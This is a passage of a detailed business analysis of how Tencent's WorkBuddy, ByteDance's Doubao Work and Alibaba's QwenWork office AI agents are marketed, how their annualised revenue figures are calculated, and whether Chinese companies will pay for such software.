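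In an office, it may also be harder than on a phone for a company to make its program the one people open first. An employer can buy several agents, and LatePost found a carmaker that had bought seats for all three. WorkBuddy accepts instructions from Feishu and DingTalk as well as from Tencent's own apps. This helps Tencent reach its rivals' customers, but it also lets an employee spend the day in Feishu and still use WorkBuddy. If that becomes normal, being opened first will be worth less than the companies assumed when they set their advertising budgets.

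### How the office campaigns differ from the chatbot giveaways

The office campaigns are far smaller than the Lunar New Year giveaways. The one billion yuan planned over six months is about an eighth of what four companies spent on the giveaways in a few weeks. Alibaba's discount on the 100,000 QwenWork plans was worth 2.8 million yuan at list prices, while its holiday vouchers cost more than five billion yuan. But the advertising budgets exclude the computing power that free users consume, which for agents could easily cost more than the advertisements.

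The companies also have revenue to set against the spending. If sales continue at the rates they announced in November, WorkBuddy and Doubao Work will together take in more than 2.6 billion yuan over six months, over twice the planned advertising for all three products. Spending 40% of sales on marketing isn't unusual for a young software business. When ByteDance spent more than 1.5 billion yuan on its holiday campaign, the Doubao chatbot was taking in less than 200 million yuan per half-year, so the company was buying an audience at eight times the chatbot's sales.

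What the companies give away has changed too. A free milk tea appeals even to people who have no use for a chatbot, but a month of QwenWork is only worth having for someone who might use it, although at 0.01 yuan some people may buy it and never open it. DoNews' *千问新物种，需要旧王李佳琦* (2026) likens the plan to the small samples that cosmetics brands hand out in the hope of selling the full-sized product. Each plan came with about 20 million tokens, which the average WorkBuddy user gets through in two days, so a keen buyer would soon have had to pay for more. The article also notes that many people don't know what to ask an agent to do, whereas they already know what face cream is for.

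The companies reply that free use leads to paid use. Tencent says the shares of WorkBuddy users who stay and who pay are both high and rising fast, according to 雷递网's *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用* (2026), but it gives neither number. Alibaba would not need many QwenWork users to renew. If one in ten of the livestream buyers did so at 28 yuan, it would collect 280,000 yuan a month and make up the discount in ten months.

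Businesses also stay longer than consumers. A delivery driver can collect his milk tea and go back to Doubao the same day, but a company that has connected an agent to its files, set its permissions and trained its staff would have to repeat that work to change supplier. One consumer-goods company told LatePost that it took about a year to decide to move from DingTalk to Feishu, although its managers saw little difference between the two products' basic functions.

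That evidence is about workplace apps, which hold years of records, but an employee can install a desktop agent in an afternoon and can presumably drop it just as quickly. It is also too early to know whether customers will keep the agents. WorkBuddy's business edition came out in June 2026 and Doubao Work in August, so no customer has yet had to decide whether to renew a one-year contract.

The argument about loyalty also supports the sceptics. If customers rarely leave, it pays to win them early, even at a loss, and all three companies know this. In August, the head of one company's office AI business told LatePost that success would mean nearly all of China's 2,000 largest companies had bought office AI and one supplier was getting more than half of the revenue. His measure is revenue rather than users, but if one supplier will take half the market, all three will overspend to be that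 supplier.

### Revenue as a way to pay for better models

虎嗅网 goes further and argues that the aim is to compete in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, rather than to make a near-term profit. On this view, the sales, the new prices and the merger of Feishu's product team into Doubao's all prepare for that contest. A model company's costs rise with use, so growth alone won't make it profitable, and its first concern is to survive and keep improving its models.

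According to the article, Doubao's paid tiers fit this pattern. The subscriptions bring in little, but they show business customers and investors that people will pay for Doubao, and ByteDance learns which functions sell and at what price. They also push competitors to decide whether to charge.

Some of the companies' actions fit this view. ByteDance's planned AI investment for 2026, more than 200 billion yuan, is over seven times the annualised revenue of its model business. Zhang Yiming has also reportedly opposed distillation, which puts the models ahead of short-term gains. Tencent develops its Hy models together with WorkBuddy, where Hy4 first became available. Running millions of office tasks a day is a good way to find out where a model fails.

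But Ma Huateng told investors that Tencent had assigned more computing power to selling model access and renting out chips in the third quarter of 2026, and that this helped cloud revenue grow faster. A company that cared only about better models would keep its chips for training. Wu has also committed to data centres that pay for themselves within three years, a promise investors can hold him to.

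The two aims needn't conflict while there is enough money and computing power, since sales fund research that improves the products. They do conflict when chips are scarce. The American rule of November 2026 has made chips scarcer, so the companies will now have to choose more often between training the next model and serving customers of the current one.

### What investors think

The remark about capability and market gains in both Semafor reports comes from *China's tech stocks are falling despite their own breakthroughs*, a late July 2026 article in The Wire China by Alicia García-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis. Within two weeks, the memory-chip maker CXMT had listed in Shanghai, a state-owned manufacturer had reportedly put a Chinese machine for printing chips into production, and Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, yet investors sold shares in all three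 fields.

García-Herrero's explanation is that each success adds a competitor to a market where prices are already falling, a condition known in China as *neijuan*, or "involution". In AI, she writes, "open weights, by design, strip the model layer of pricing power". Because anyone can run Kimi K3, providers cannot charge much extra for it. She doubts this will change while China's leading models remain open-weight.

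She also gives two causes from outside China that Semafor left out. The news about the chip machine set off a fall in technology shares across the region, including a drop of more than 10% in South Korea's main index in one day. Investors everywhere had also begun to ask for proof that AI spending would pay off.

Her argument applies best to companies that sell little besides a model. Alibaba earns money by renting out the computers that run Kimi, and Tencent by offering Kimi inside WorkBuddy, so a cheap, excellent model from another company can help both. But they are safe from involution only if customers will pay for the services around the model, and the history of Chinese workplace apps is discouraging.

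Much of the fall in share prices came before the turn to business customers. By 30 June, Tencent and Alibaba had each fallen by more than 29%, a combined loss of $337 billion, according to The Business Times' *China misses out on AI boom* (2026). ByteDance is private and has no public share price.

The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, lost 40% in under four months, *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) reported in late October. In mid-July, Zhang Shidong's *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters* (2026) had suggested that strong AI earnings and foreign money could soon end the fall. The Hang Seng Tech index, which covers 30 large companies listed in Hong Kong, including Alibaba and Tencent, fell to a two-year low in November (안, 2026, *中 기술주 지수 시총, 2300조 증발"…창업판 지수 6월 대비 49% 하락*). By 25 November it was down nearly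 39% for the year, on course for its worst year on record (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Bubble Has Burst*).

Tencent's November results come closest to a test of what investors think of office AI. Tencent gave its first revenue figure for WorkBuddy on 18 November, and its shares closed 6.8% lower the next day. InfoQuest's *ฮั่งเส็งปิดร่วง 453.13 จุด* (2026) attributes the fall to slower revenue growth, lower adjusted operating profit and the cost of AI investment. Alibaba's shares were also down 5.4% on the morning of 19 November, according to 每日经济新闻's *恒生指数一度跌超2% 腾讯控股跌超6%* (2026). WorkBuddy's revenue was too small to help Tencent's shares much, since $500 million a year is about 0.4% of the company's sales.

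With that day's loss, Tencent was down about 41% for the year, only slightly more than the index. Oil prices, interest rates and American chip controls were also pushing down Chinese technology shares. Investors clearly doubt that AI spending will pay off soon, but their selling is weak evidence about office agents in particular.

### Facts that would tell the two views apart

Both sides can expect more users, more advertising and more revenue in 2027, so growth alone won't settle the dispute. These facts would be more useful:

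| What to watch | If the companies are mainly buying users | If they are building a paying business |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals after a free or cheap month | Few people pay full price, and new offers follow | Enough people pay to cover the offer |
| Use after advertising falls | It drops, as Yuanbao's did after the holiday | It holds steady |
| Response to a competitor's discount | The others match it | The others keep their prices and limit free use |
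| Use of scarce chips | Free users and model training come first | Paying customers come first |
| One-year contracts, from mid-2027 | Many customers leave or buy fewer seats | Most renew, and many buy more |

On early evidence, Alibaba's QwenWork fits the sceptics' description best. Alibaba was offering free months in November, while Tencent ended a free offer in WorkBuddy on the 15th and ByteDance began moving its AI coworkers onto a paid allowance. The QwenWork plans sold on Li Jiaqi's show began to run out in early December, and the number of buyers who then paid 28 yuan would be the first real measure of whether such offers work.

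## What the published revenue figures measure

Supporters and sceptics of the turn to business customers cite the same few annualised revenue figures. ByteDance reports $4 billion for its models and two billion yuan for Doubao Work. Tencent reports $500 million for WorkBuddy, and Alibaba reported eight billion yuan for its models and applications in May 2026. Each company chose which period to annualise and which products to include, so a larger figure doesn't always mean a larger business.

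### How one good week becomes a good year

To annualise its revenue, a company multiplies a month's sales by 12, or a week's by about 52. For a growing business, the result is more than it earned in the past year and may be less than it will earn in the next. If sales grow by 10% a month, the company will earn about twice the current annualised figure over the next 12 months.

The shorter the period a revenue figure covers, the more a single good week affects it. For example, an office agent might normally have sales of six million yuan a day, but nine million a day in the week after a new model comes out.

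| Period scaled up to a year | Annualised revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 2.2 |
| The good week | 3.3 |
| Four weeks, including the good one | 2.5 |
| Thirteen weeks, including the good one | 2.3 |

The good week brings in 21 million yuan more than an ordinary one, but a company that annualises that week's revenue can announce a figure 1.1 billion yuan higher.

### ByteDance's $4 billion

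ByteDance based its figure on average consumption in July 2026, according to Caixin's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). In cloud billing, consumption usually means the value of what customers use in a period, regardless of when they pay. A month is a better basis than a week. The figure comes to about 27.2 billion yuan a year, or 2.3 billion for July alone. By comparison, 虎嗅网 reports that Volcano Engine took in about 1.5 billion yuan from model access in all of 2025.

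But ByteDance had not yet earned $4 billion from AI in any year, despite headlines such as The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026). Volcano Engine's targets for 2026 were lower. In March it was already raising its 10 billion yuan target, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), and 虎嗅网 gives the new target for model access as 15 billion yuan. At July's rate, the second half of the year would bring in 13.6 billion yuan. Either Volcano Engine was well ahead of its target, or the $4 billion includes revenue from elsewhere, such as Doubao subscriptions.

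ByteDance described the figure as revenue from its "large-model business", which does not specify what it counted. Douyin and other ByteDance businesses also use these models. If they pay Volcano Engine on the company's internal books, those payments could be part of "consumption", even though they would not be sales to anyone outside ByteDance.

The best-documented part of the total is revenue from Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, which has little to do with office work. 虎嗅网 reports that Seedance was taking in more than one billion yuan a month. At that rate it brings in at least 12 billion yuan a year, or about 44% of the $4 billion. Its customers include makers of short online dramas, who use it to produce in weeks what used to take months. Doubao Work contributed nothing to the July figure because it launched in late August. The $4 billion is therefore good evidence that businesses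 pay ByteDance for AI, but weak evidence that they pay for AI in their workplace apps.

ByteDance also said that its annualised revenue exceeded that of all other Chinese model companies combined. The figures 虎嗅网 collected roughly support this:

- Alibaba: 8 billion yuan in May
- Zhipu: 6.8 billion in July
- DeepSeek: between 2.7 and 3.4 billion in July
- Moonshot AI: about 2 billion in June

These add up to at most 20.2 billion yuan, against ByteDance's 27.2 billion, although the list leaves out Tencent and MiniMax. In August, Alibaba raised its own figure to more than 16 billion, which brings the four rivals' total to about 28 billion, slightly more than ByteDance had in July. ByteDance had probably grown by August too, but a comparison that can change this much in a month is weak evidence of who will lead for long.

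### How much of it comes from businesses

虎嗅网 estimates that businesses supply about nine tenths of ByteDance's model revenue, mainly because the Doubao app took in less than one million yuan a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the app would bring in less than 365 million yuan a year, or 1.3% of the $4 billion. The estimate is also based on Seedance's sales, Volcano Engine's lead in selling model access, and a comparison with ByteDance's rivals. DeepSeek gets about 90% of its revenue from selling access to its models, and Moonshot AI gets more than 70%.

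The exact share of revenue that comes from businesses is uncertain because the figures cover different periods. Doubao's paid tiers began on 24 June, so the app's first-half revenue includes almost no subscriptions, while the $4 billion figure comes from the tiers' first full month. If 3.3 million people, less than 2% of Doubao's daily users, bought the standard plan at 68 yuan a month, consumers would supply a tenth of the total. Even with twice as many subscribers, businesses would supply about 80%, so the conclusion that most of the money comes from businesses is fairly safe.

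Business customers are also hard to tell apart from consumers. In this estimate, a freelance film-maker who buys Seedance videos looks like a business customer, while an office worker who pays for her own Doubao subscription to write reports looks like a consumer. As agents spread, more customers will be hard to classify.

### WorkBuddy's seven days

Accounts differ on which week Tencent's figure is based on. 卫夕指北, who went through the record of the call on 18 November, quotes Martin Lau as saying that WorkBuddy's annualised gross revenue over "the past seven days" had passed $500 million. Yicai Global and TMTPost's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上* also give the latest seven days. Two weeks later, 晚点LatePost wrote that Tencent had used the seven days with the highest revenue. Lau's quoted words support the first version, but both could be true, because the latest week is often the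 highest for a product growing this fast.

That week was also unusual because Hy4 had come out on 4 November and WorkBuddy's temporary free offer ended on the 15th. People who had got used to using the agent for free then had to buy tokens, and some may have bought several weeks' worth. If Tencent records revenue when customers buy tokens rather than when they use them, those purchases raised that week's revenue relative to the weeks that followed. A figure for all of November or December would show how much of the revenue lasted.

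Actual sales up to that point were much smaller than $500 million. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the annualised figure equals about 840 million yuan a quarter. Because WorkBuddy was growing so quickly, it almost certainly sold less per week in the third quarter than in mid-November, which would put its third-quarter revenue below 840 million yuan. Second-quarter revenue was less than a fifth of the third quarter's, so it was below 170 million yuan. WorkBuddy's sales for the six months to September were therefore no more than about one billion yuan, or $150 million.

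Another reason for caution is that WorkBuddy also sells access to other companies' models, so its gross revenue can include money Tencent pays to those companies. Suppose a customer spends 100 yuan on Kimi through WorkBuddy, and Tencent pays Moonshot AI 70 yuan for that access. Gross revenue is 100 yuan, but Tencent keeps only 30. If Tencent instead runs the open-weight version of Kimi on its own servers, it keeps the full 100 yuan, out of which it pays for the computing.

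Whether a company reports gross or net revenue can change its headline figure considerably. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. The figure was about $50 billion by the company's usual method, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Sources said the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full.

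The $500 million a year is about $1.37 million a day, by 降噪NoNoise's calculation, but very few users probably spend close to the average of 0.9 yuan a day. If 7,000 users each spent 40,000 yuan a month on tokens, as Lau said some do, they would account for all of WorkBuddy's revenue. Tencent's figure could come from many small customers, or from a small group of very heavy users alongside millions who pay nothing.

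### Doubao Work's two billion yuan

ByteDance's figure for Doubao Work covers only business customers, so it excludes individuals who subscribe through Douyin livestreams. In November, ByteDance did not say what period the figure covered. Yicai Global calls it "annual recurring revenue", the original meaning of ARR, which software companies use for the yearly value of signed subscriptions. Chinese companies and reporters now also use ARR for any sales scaled up to a year, as with WorkBuddy's seven days of sales. A company that signs a one-year contract for 1,000 seats has committed to paying until the contract ends, but a customer who buys tokens one week may not buy any the next.

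The larger problem is that ByteDance sells Doubao Work together with Feishu, according to LatePost, so it has to decide how much of each joint sale to credit to each product. For example, Feishu's prices in July, before Doubao Work came out, were 68 yuan for Doubao, 120 for Feishu and 99 for a joint plan. If ByteDance divided the 99 yuan in proportion to the separate prices, Doubao would get about 36 yuan. If it credited the whole sale to Doubao, the same customer would add almost three times as much to the Doubao figure.

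If a company that already paid for Feishu moves to a joint plan, part of Doubao Work's revenue may be money ByteDance was already receiving. ByteDance could also count the same sale in Feishu's annualised revenue, so the two products' figures can't be reliably added together without knowing how ByteDance divides the sales.

For the same reason, WorkBuddy's $500 million doesn't prove that Tencent is ahead of ByteDance in selling agents to companies. 降噪NoNoise concluded that Tencent had caught up with ByteDance, but warned that the two companies might calculate their figures differently. Doubao Work's two billion yuan, which excludes individual subscribers, is about 60% of WorkBuddy's revenue. If individuals account for more than 40% of WorkBuddy's revenue, Doubao Work earns more from businesses. Doubao Work's figure comes to 0.7 yuan a day for each of its eight million daily users, not far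 below WorkBuddy's 0.9.

### Alibaba's two AI figures

Eddie Wu gave the eight billion yuan figure on a results call in May 2026 as the annualised revenue of Alibaba's models and applications. 虎嗅网 describes it as everything Alibaba Cloud earns from AI, including rent for computing power, but the figure is too small for that. Alibaba told shareholders in a June letter that AI-related products made up 30% of its cloud revenue from outside customers in the March quarter. Eight billion yuan a year is two billion a quarter, so if it covered all AI revenue, outside customers would have spent less than seven billion yuan on the cloud that quarter, compared with the roughly 35 billion they spent in the next.

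Alibaba publishes a narrow revenue figure that covers only models and applications, and a broad one that covers all AI-related products in its cloud business, including rented computing power. The broad figure is actual revenue for a quarter, so it is more reliable than a figure based on a month or a week. Alibaba reported 17.9 billion yuan for the September quarter. Multiplied by four, that is about 72 billion yuan ($10.7 billion) a year.

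Alibaba leads on the broad figure, with an AI business more than two and a half times as large as ByteDance's, but ByteDance leads on the narrow one, with 27.2 billion yuan in July compared with Alibaba's 16 billion in August. The narrow comparison is fairer because Volcano Engine also rents out computing power, and ByteDance's figure for its "large-model business" probably excludes most of that revenue. But even the narrow figures may cover different products, since nobody outside the two companies knows exactly what they include.

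AI Labs and Applications, a new segment in Alibaba's accounts, had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, an annual rate of nearly 18 billion. That is close to the August figure for models and applications, but the match may be a coincidence, because the cloud segment also sells model access.

Tencent can't be placed in this comparison. Its $500 million figure covers only one product, WorkBuddy, while ByteDance's $4 billion covers a whole model business. Tencent also sells model access and rents out chips. Revenue from model access more than tripled between the second and third quarters, and revenue from renting out chips rose by more than 30%, but Tencent gave no amounts. 卫夕指北 complains that Tencent hasn't disclosed the size of its cloud business either.

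### The figures beside OpenAI's

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The Chinese figures look small next to it:

| Business | Period scaled up | Billion yuan a year | Billion dollars a year | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, all AI-related cloud products | July to September 2026 | 72 | 10.7 | 21% |
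| ByteDance, large-model business | July 2026 | 27 | 4 | 8% |
| Alibaba, models and applications | Not stated; announced in August 2026 | More than 16 | 2.4 | 5% |
| WorkBuddy | Seven days in November 2026 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Doubao Work, business customers only | Not stated; announced in November 2026 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6% |

The percentages are only a guide to scale. ByteDance's figure is four months older than OpenAI's, so the real gap between them is probably smaller than the table shows. The comparison using Alibaba's broad figure is too generous to Alibaba, because much of that revenue comes from renting out the kind of computing power that OpenAI has to buy. The office agents WorkBuddy and Doubao Work together take in less than 2% of what OpenAI does, a gap so wide that these adjustments hardly matter.

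### Volcano Engine's half of the market

Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, told a conference in June that the company had 49.5% of China's public-cloud MaaS market, 虎嗅网 reports. Its share a year earlier was 37.5%, according to figures cited by Caixin. The difference of 12 percentage points measures Volcano Engine's gain only if both shares count the same thing, and the account of Tan's speech doesn't explain how he calculated his.

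Market share in this business can mean a share of tokens or a share of revenue. Suppose a market has two companies that each process 50 trillion tokens a day, but one charges three times as much as the other. Each processes half the tokens, but the cheaper company earns only a quarter of the revenue. Prices for model access in China vary widely, so a supplier with low prices will have a larger share of tokens than of revenue.

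The share also covers only the public cloud, so it excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, as many banks and state-owned companies prefer to do. Volcano Engine's figure of 180 trillion tokens a day cannot be used to check the share, because it includes ByteDance's own use.

Alibaba also leads a market, with 42% of China's "full-stack AI cloud services" according to 降噪NoNoise. That category covers more of what Alibaba sells. As with the revenue figures, ByteDance looks strongest when the measure is access to models, and Alibaba when it includes the underlying computing.

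### What counts as a customer

Lau claims that 60% of China's 100 largest companies are WorkBuddy customers, but these companies may not all pay for office agents. Someone in the industry told LatePost that suppliers can count a company as a customer even if it pays nothing. Its staff may only need to have used a few AI functions in WeCom, a Feishu document, DingTalk or the software Taobao gives its merchants. A large company has tens of thousands of employees, so some of them will have tried almost any free function.

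LatePost doesn't accuse Tencent in particular of counting this way. Even if all 60 companies did pay, they would bring in little money. A Tencent Cloud salesperson told LatePost that a company with more than 10,000 staff may start with only 100 seats. At the list price of 198 yuan per seat a month, 60 such companies would bring in about 14 million yuan a year, or 0.4% of WorkBuddy's annualised revenue. Tencent also claims that half of the 500 largest companies are customers. If all 250 of them bought 100 seats each, they would bring in less than 2% of that revenue.

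For the 60 largest customers to provide half of WorkBuddy's revenue, each would have to buy nearly 12,000 seats at the list price, or spend the equivalent on tokens. Some of China's biggest companies employ hundreds of thousands of people and could easily do that. But Tencent has published neither the number of seats it has sold nor the share of revenue that comes from large companies. Without at least one of these figures, the 60% mainly shows that WorkBuddy has access to large companies.

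User numbers have a similar weakness. QuestMobile counted more than 46.7 million monthly users for QwenWork in a 1 December report cited by LatePost. The figures for WorkBuddy (10 million) and Doubao Work (eight million) are for daily users, so they aren't directly comparable. QuestMobile's count also includes people who use QwenWork inside DingTalk, so an employee who does this once a month counts as much as one who works with the agent every day.

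Alibaba's figure of 100,000 paying customers for Accio is more useful because it excludes people who have only tried the product. None of the three companies has published a comparable number for its office agent.

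## Will Chinese companies pay for AI in their office software?

Most Chinese companies have avoided paying much for office software. Agents may change that because they do some of the work themselves. No one-year contract for an agent has come up for renewal yet, so the best evidence comes from the history of business software in China and from the people now trying to sell agents.

### Why business software has sold poorly

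Yonyou, which makes accounting and management software, is the largest company in China's market for business software and related services, but it has only 4.1% of that market, according to its draft prospectus of December 2025. Its revenue fell from 9.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 8.8 billion in 2024. If all of its 2024 revenue counts towards its share, the Chinese market is worth about 215 billion yuan, or $30 billion. The prospectus puts the world market at $381 billion, so on this estimate China buys about 8% of the world's business software, although it has about 17% of the world's economy. An investor writing for TechNode (2020) found no Chinese equivalent of Salesforce, Adobe or ServiceNow, three large American software companies.

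Many Chinese companies used unlicensed software long before the internet companies began giving theirs away, and the consultancy Bain thinks this history shaped the whole market. 丁 recalls that in early 2020 ByteDance offered small and medium-sized companies three free years of Feishu's business edition, so those that accepted didn't have to pay until 2023.

Companies that do pay often want software made for them. Joshua Wu of the investment firm GGV said in a 2020 TechNode interview that a program designed for all Chinese businesses is hard to sell because they differ so much. Office agents are programs of this kind. A maker of brake parts and a chain of tea shops can both use one to prepare slides, but each would pay more for an agent built around its own way of setting prices. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the AI supplier AInnovation, told Yicai Global that AI has to be part of specific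 business processes to create real value. He has an interest in saying this because his company sells such projects, but Yonyou's experience supports his claim. Yonyou partly blames its uneven revenue on the time it takes to win and serve large customers with complicated needs.

Labour is also cheaper in China than in the United States, as EqualOcean's *How Chinese SaaS Firms Survive Globalization* points out, so software has to save more time to be worth its price. Suppose an office worker costs a Chinese employer 10,000 yuan a month, or about 57 yuan an hour. A seat of WorkBuddy's business edition, which lists at 198 yuan, would have to save that worker three and a half hours a month to pay for itself. For an American who costs $8,000 a month, it would only have to save about 40 minutes. The advisory firm Dezan Shira expects rising wages to make hiring a less sensible way to solve business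 problems.

About 99% of Chinese companies are small or medium-sized, and Dezan Shira notes that the less experienced ones often don't understand what business software would do for them. A company that needs 20 seats would pay Tencent less than 4,000 yuan a month, which would cover few sales visits. EqualOcean also lists low revenue per customer and high cancellation rates among the industry's problems.

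Chinese companies have also long preferred to spend money on winning customers, according to 晚点LatePost, so an office agent has to compete with advertising for the budget.

This could change. Chinese companies readily adopt new software when they can see a high return, according to Joshua Wu's interview. But investors have been too early before. Venture capital firms put 12 billion yuan into 96 Chinese SaaS companies in the first nine months of 2020 (TechNode, 2020), and four years later the market leader's sales were falling.

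### How few DingTalk customers paid

The three workplace apps had some success in charging before agents arrived. Cao (2024), in *Alibaba’s workplace collaboration tool DingTalk hits revenue milestone*, reported how they stood:

| App | Annual recurring revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| DingTalk | Over $200 million in the six months to September 2024 | Planned to break even in 2025 |
| Feishu | Over $300 million expected for 2024 | Not yet profitable |
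| WeCom | Not published | Expected to make a profit before the other two |

DingTalk had 25 million business customers at the end of 2023 and was earning an average of about $8 a year from each. Its president, Ye Jun, said it had needed money from Alibaba to survive, which he called "unhealthy".

In August 2025, DingTalk (2025) counted more than 26 million organisations as customers, of which over 190,000, or about 0.7%, paid. Many of the others are probably tiny or inactive, so this share understates how willing established companies are to pay. But not all the paying organisations were large. About 4,100 companies listed on China's mainland exchanges used DingTalk, and even if they all paid, they would make up only 2% of the paying organisations.

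Feishu earned more with far fewer users because some companies wanted its shared documents and tables enough to pay for them. WeCom's paid tools mainly help businesses manage their customers on WeChat, which fits companies' preference for spending on sales.

The share of users who pay for AI assistants is low outside China too. In a September 2026 commentary on 虎嗅网, 王雪然 puts it at 3.3% for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and about 6.8% for WPS, a Chinese office suite. The two figures may not count users in the same way. But Microsoft has persuaded only a small minority to pay extra for AI, even though it sells to companies that have paid for its office software for decades.

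### What salespeople told LatePost

For its December article on office AI, LatePost spoke to salespeople at all three companies. One at Tencent Cloud had sold between 100 and 200 WorkBuddy seats in eight months. One at Volcano Engine had sold no Doubao Work seats since it launched in August, and their best prospect for an order before the end of the year was a company with about 1,000 staff. A third, at Alibaba Cloud, said most of their QwenWork customers were still trying it out.

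LatePost interviewed only a few people, so others may have sold far more. Tencent's result also looks worse than it is because WorkBuddy's business edition came out about two months into the eight-month period.

The low price of a seat is a more lasting problem. A customer that buys 100 WorkBuddy seats at the list price pays 237,600 yuan a year, which LatePost says doesn't cover one salesperson's pay. Senior salespeople at Tencent Cloud usually have to bring in tens of millions of yuan a year. One who sold only WorkBuddy would need to sell about 8,400 seats to reach 20 million.

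All three salespeople would rather sell computing power or access to models, which bring in more money for the same time with the customer. The Tencent salesperson had no target for WorkBuddy seats and had left most of the work to a few new graduates.

Volcano Engine does set a target for the salesperson's team, which has to sell about 3,000 seats a year across Doubao Work, the programming tool TRAE and other products. These products count for 10% of the performance assessment, while models count for 40%. Even at WorkBuddy's price, 3,000 seats would bring in only about seven million yuan a year. Until November, Feishu and Volcano Engine staff could visit a customer together but recorded their sales separately. ByteDance then began to combine the two sales systems, almost four months after putting both teams under Tan Dai.

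Most of WorkBuddy's revenue probably comes from individual users and from tokens. The Tencent salesperson estimated that 100 to 200 colleagues in Beijing sell directly to internet companies. If 200 of them had each sold 200 seats, those seats would bring in 95 million yuan a year, less than 3% of WorkBuddy's annualised revenue. Sales to other industries, in other cities and through resellers add to that.

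Tencent relies on resellers to reach small companies. A reseller in a provincial city may already know several hundred local businesses, and can install the software and answer questions afterwards. Tencent's own staff concentrate on large customers and on industries such as finance. For finance, Tencent has made an edition of WorkBuddy that helps with investment research, compliance and credit checks.

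### From a trial to wider use

A large company can take a year or more to go from a first trial to everyday use. Suppose a machinery maker with 10,000 staff becomes interested in an office agent:

1. **Trial.** A few departments try the agent on their own work. Managers often don't know in advance which jobs it will suit.
2. **Security review.** The IT and legal departments check which files the agent can open, where the data goes and who is responsible if it makes a mistake.
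3. **Tender.** Several departments approve the budget, and suppliers bid for the contract. LatePost reports that approving a project, holding the tender and making the purchase take a large company about half a year.
4. **Connection to old systems.** The machinery maker keeps its orders, stock and accounts in programs of different ages, each with its own access rules. Its IT staff or an outside contractor have to connect them to the agent.
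5. **Wider use.** The first order may cover only 100 people. For about six months after a contract is signed, Feishu's sales staff help the customer run workshops and internal competitions so that more departments start using the product.

A company that began this process in August 2026 would probably sign in early 2027 and use the agent widely in the second half of that year. So the lack of orders in the autumn is weak evidence about how many large companies will eventually buy.

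Slow purchases also make it hard to win with a better product. A salesperson told LatePost that a lead in any one function rarely lasts six months, so the agent that did best in the trial may no longer be the best when the customer signs. Personal relationships therefore matter more. Feishu's sales staff try to meet decision-makers, especially the heirs of family companies, who tend to be keener on new software and on using AI to reorganise the business. The staff look for them at business courses and industry conferences, and sometimes play tennis with them.

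Support from senior executives also helps after the purchase. At the state-owned carmaker Changan, they had to start using AI before department heads introduced it to their staff, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Office Agents Rivalry Shifts From Desktop to Enterprise Market*.

### Three customers, three different decisions

The consumer-goods company that took about a year to replace DingTalk with Feishu made the switch because of AI. It had set up an AI team in 2025. By early 2026, its IT and personnel departments had reviewed the staff's work and picked three kinds of job in which AI could take over repetitive tasks: placing online ads, supporting business clients, and keeping in touch with customers through private chats and groups.

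Feishu attracted the managers with its online community, where individual users share ways they have used AI. The managers couldn't tell which parts of the business would benefit, so they hoped employees would recognise their own tasks in other people's examples. Feishu won this customer by showing it what to use AI for, which a company with a slightly better model could not easily have matched.

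A second company, a large global consumer business, pays for both Feishu and WeCom. It considers Feishu better for office work but much more expensive, and its shops need WeCom to message customers. The company is still comparing prices, so it could cut Feishu seats even if it still considers Feishu the better product.

The carmaker that bought seats for all three office agents concluded, after trying them, that an office agent was easier to develop than it had thought. It also found that it still needed its own people to adapt its systems and protect its data, whichever agent it bought. It is now considering building one itself.

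### Building an agent instead of buying one

A few years ago, the carmaker would have needed a large team of engineers or an IT company for such a project. AI programming tools now let a company's own staff or a small contractor do it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all sell these tools, so they have helped create competition for their own office agents.

LatePost describes two small contractors. One spent a month working with the owner of a tax and accounting firm that had done almost no business online. They connected 15 steps, from writing and publishing articles to messaging interested readers on WeCom and referring those readers to the sales staff. The contractor estimates that the system does the work of a team with three or four roles using a sixth of the labour, and brings in seven or eight new clients a month. The other contractor spent a few weeks adapting internal tools for a manufacturer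 with annual sales of several billion yuan.

| Purchase | Price (yuan) | WorkBuddy seats the money would buy for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 WorkBuddy seats | 19,800 a month | 100 |
| System for the tax firm | 2,980 a month | 15 |
| Tools for the manufacturer | 300,000, paid once | 126 |

The tax firm pays about 400 yuan for each new client, which is easy to compare with the cost of advertising. Fifteen WorkBuddy seats would cost the same, but the firm would have to work out for itself how to turn them into sales. LatePost similarly argues that speeding up one step gives traditional companies little reason to keep paying, because finding customers, quoting prices, delivering goods and collecting payment all depend on one another.

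These are the contractors' own figures. The contractor said changing how the owner thought about the work may have mattered even more than building the system. But it is hard to spend a month of a skilled person's time on each of thousands of customers who pay 2,980 yuan a month, and a large supplier couldn't afford to give such small customers that much attention.

Companies that build their own agents still need a model. If they rent one from ByteDance's Volcano Engine or Alibaba Cloud, the seller loses the software seats but keeps the model rental, which is worth more and which its sales staff already prefer to sell. ByteDance and Alibaba get nothing if the customer runs a free open-weight model on its own machines.

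### What companies already pay for

Chinese companies are willing to pay for AI models. Lizzie Li of the research firm IDC puts the market for using them through the public cloud at 3.07 billion yuan in 2025, more than half of it in the second half. By July 2026, ByteDance alone reported about 2.3 billion yuan a month for its model business, although that includes a lot of video. Li describes a separate market for models installed on customers' own machines, mainly in government, finance and energy.

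Chinese companies also pay for AI in the software that runs their accounts, stock and orders. IDC estimates that they spent $315.7 million on AI when upgrading these systems in 2025, almost double the 2024 figure, according to Chinascope. Mistakes and delays in these systems directly cost money, so the benefit of an improvement is easier to see than in a chat app.

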